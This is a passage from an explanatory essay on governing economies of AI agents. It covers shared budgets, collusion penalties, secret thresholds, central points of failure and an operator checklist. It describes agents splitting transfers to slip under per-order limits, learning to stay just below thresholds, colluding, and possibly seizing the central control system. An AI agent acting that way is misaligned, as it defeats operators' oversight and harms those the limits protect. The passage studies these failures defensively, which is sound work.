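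The paper reports no experiments, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures still need development. Other researchers have tested some of the parts separately. Mohammadi's simulation and Heng's trial support using shared limits that software enforces, the simulated markets of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues support financial penalties, and *Agent Bazaar* gives some support for detecting false identities. None of these tests shows how the four layers would work together. *AgentCity* (2026), another broad design for governing agent economies, also has no results from its two planned experiments and describes its safety figures as hypotheses.

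### Objections and replies

Group rules can punish agents that act independently of one another. One of the measures in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) penalises pairs of agents that interact unusually often, and this could include a shop and its regular supplier. An operator can limit the harm by using such patterns only to start a review, and by letting agents show that they are independent, as American commodity regulators do for some related companies.

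Even a correctly identified group can contain innocent members. In Mohammadi's simulation, a rogue team used so much of the shared budget that another team got only 48 per cent of its work through. Adding a sub-budget equal to 60 per cent of the total raised this to 89 per cent.

A group may also split its activity to stay under a threshold. This defeats rules that count actions or check each one separately, but not a shared budget that limits the combined amount. When simulated attackers divided a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the limits on individual orders let all of it through. The shared budget let through only $459,000, however small the orders were. This works only if every order draws on the same budget, so it still requires reliable identities.

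Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, and recommend keeping some thresholds secret and changing them. This could also weaken the magnet effect, because agents cannot rush to act before a limit if they don't know where it is. But honest users would find it harder to plan and to challenge a decision they thought was wrong. In the spending example, the company could publish the budget and keep only the trigger secret.

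Central control creates a single point of failure. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) warns that if all agents communicate through one central node, an attacker who compromises that node can paralyse the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues add that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central system for their own purposes.

Dividing the budget in advance reduces this dependence. Heng gave the agent that ran commands a fixed share of 14 and the agent that checked the work a share of 6, and no team exceeded the limit in five runs. But fixed shares cause delays when demand is uneven. If the company with 200 purchasing agents divided its $30,000 equally among ten teams of 20, each team would run out on about one ordinary day in 12, and at least one team would have to wait on about 60 per cent of days, compared with one day in 3,600 for the shared budget.

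*Agent Contracts* offers a compromise. Agents receive separate shares, but a reserve of 10 to 15 per cent covers unexpected needs, and whatever agents don't use returns to a common pool. This brings back a central system, although agents could continue on their own shares if it failed.

Strict separation can also prevent useful cooperation. In another of Heng's experiments, agents had to decide which terms in different catalogues meant the same thing. An agent that saw all the catalogues left no hidden contradictions in 40 tasks. When separate agents each saw only two catalogues, the combined results contained contradictions in nine tasks. Checking each pair of catalogues found none of these. Checking the combined results allowed the agents to remove them all, but they discarded 47 links between terms in the process, which slightly reduced accuracy.

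Anderson wants agents that can benefit from working together without colluding, and thinks researchers are far from knowing how to achieve this. A reasonable starting point is to let agents communicate through a channel that people can inspect, and to separate only agents that need to be independent, such as a worker and the agent that checks its work. The main drawback is the effort of reading what passes through the channel.

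### Checking an existing rule

An operator can check a rule in five steps:

1. Name the unit. Decide whether the rule applies to an agent, an account, an owner or a shared resource, and find out how easily one actor could become several units.
2. Write down which of the four assumptions the rule needs, and the evidence for each.
3. Calculate the total it permits by multiplying the individual limit by the largest possible number of agents, including any that agents can create. Compare the result with what the shared resource or the people affected can withstand.
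4. Work out what happens if every agent triggers the rule at once. Include the effect of the response it requires, such as stopping, selling or asking a person for help.
5. Test the rule on the same agents working separately and then with a way to communicate, giving both groups the same total computing budget. Expose all the agents to one shared event, and measure the combined result as well as each agent's compliance.
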